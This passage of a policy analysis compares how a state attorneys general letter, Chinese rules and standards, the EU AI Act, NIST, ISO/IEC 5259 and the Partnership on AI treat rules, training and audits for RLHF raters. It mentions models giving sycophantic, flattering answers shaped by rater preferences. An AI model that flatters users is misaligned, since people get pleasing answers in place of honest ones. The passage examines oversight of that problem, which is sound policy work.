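Disclosure of this kind would also be of limited help with sycophancy. A company could earn credit for publishing its raters' wages and countries without revealing whether those raters prefer flattering answers. The letter has a similar gap. The attorneys general want public reports on datasets and on areas where models could be sycophantic, but they don't ask how many raters completed the training or how the raters' choices changed afterward.

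| Source | Binding? | Written rules | Training | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys General, letter | No, but warns of existing laws | Policy on sycophantic and delusional outputs | Everyone who provides RLHF | Models, not preference data |
| China, Interim Measures, Article 8 | Yes, for public services | Clear, specific and workable labeling rules | Necessary training for labeling staff | Quality assessment and sample checks |
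| China, GB/T 45674-2025 | No, recommended | Covers labeling rules | Covers labeling staff | Covers checks on labels |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Labeling procedures, with documentation | No specific duty for raters | Check data for certain biases |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | None for raters | None for raters | Documentation of data, no audit for flattery |
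| NIST profile | No | Suggests documenting RLHF approaches | Nothing specific to sycophancy | Suggests documenting data quality |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No, unless a contract requires it | Guidance on organizing labeling | Nothing specific to sycophancy | Data quality measures and processes |
| Partnership on AI | No | Tested instructions | Training materials where needed | Pilot before the main project |
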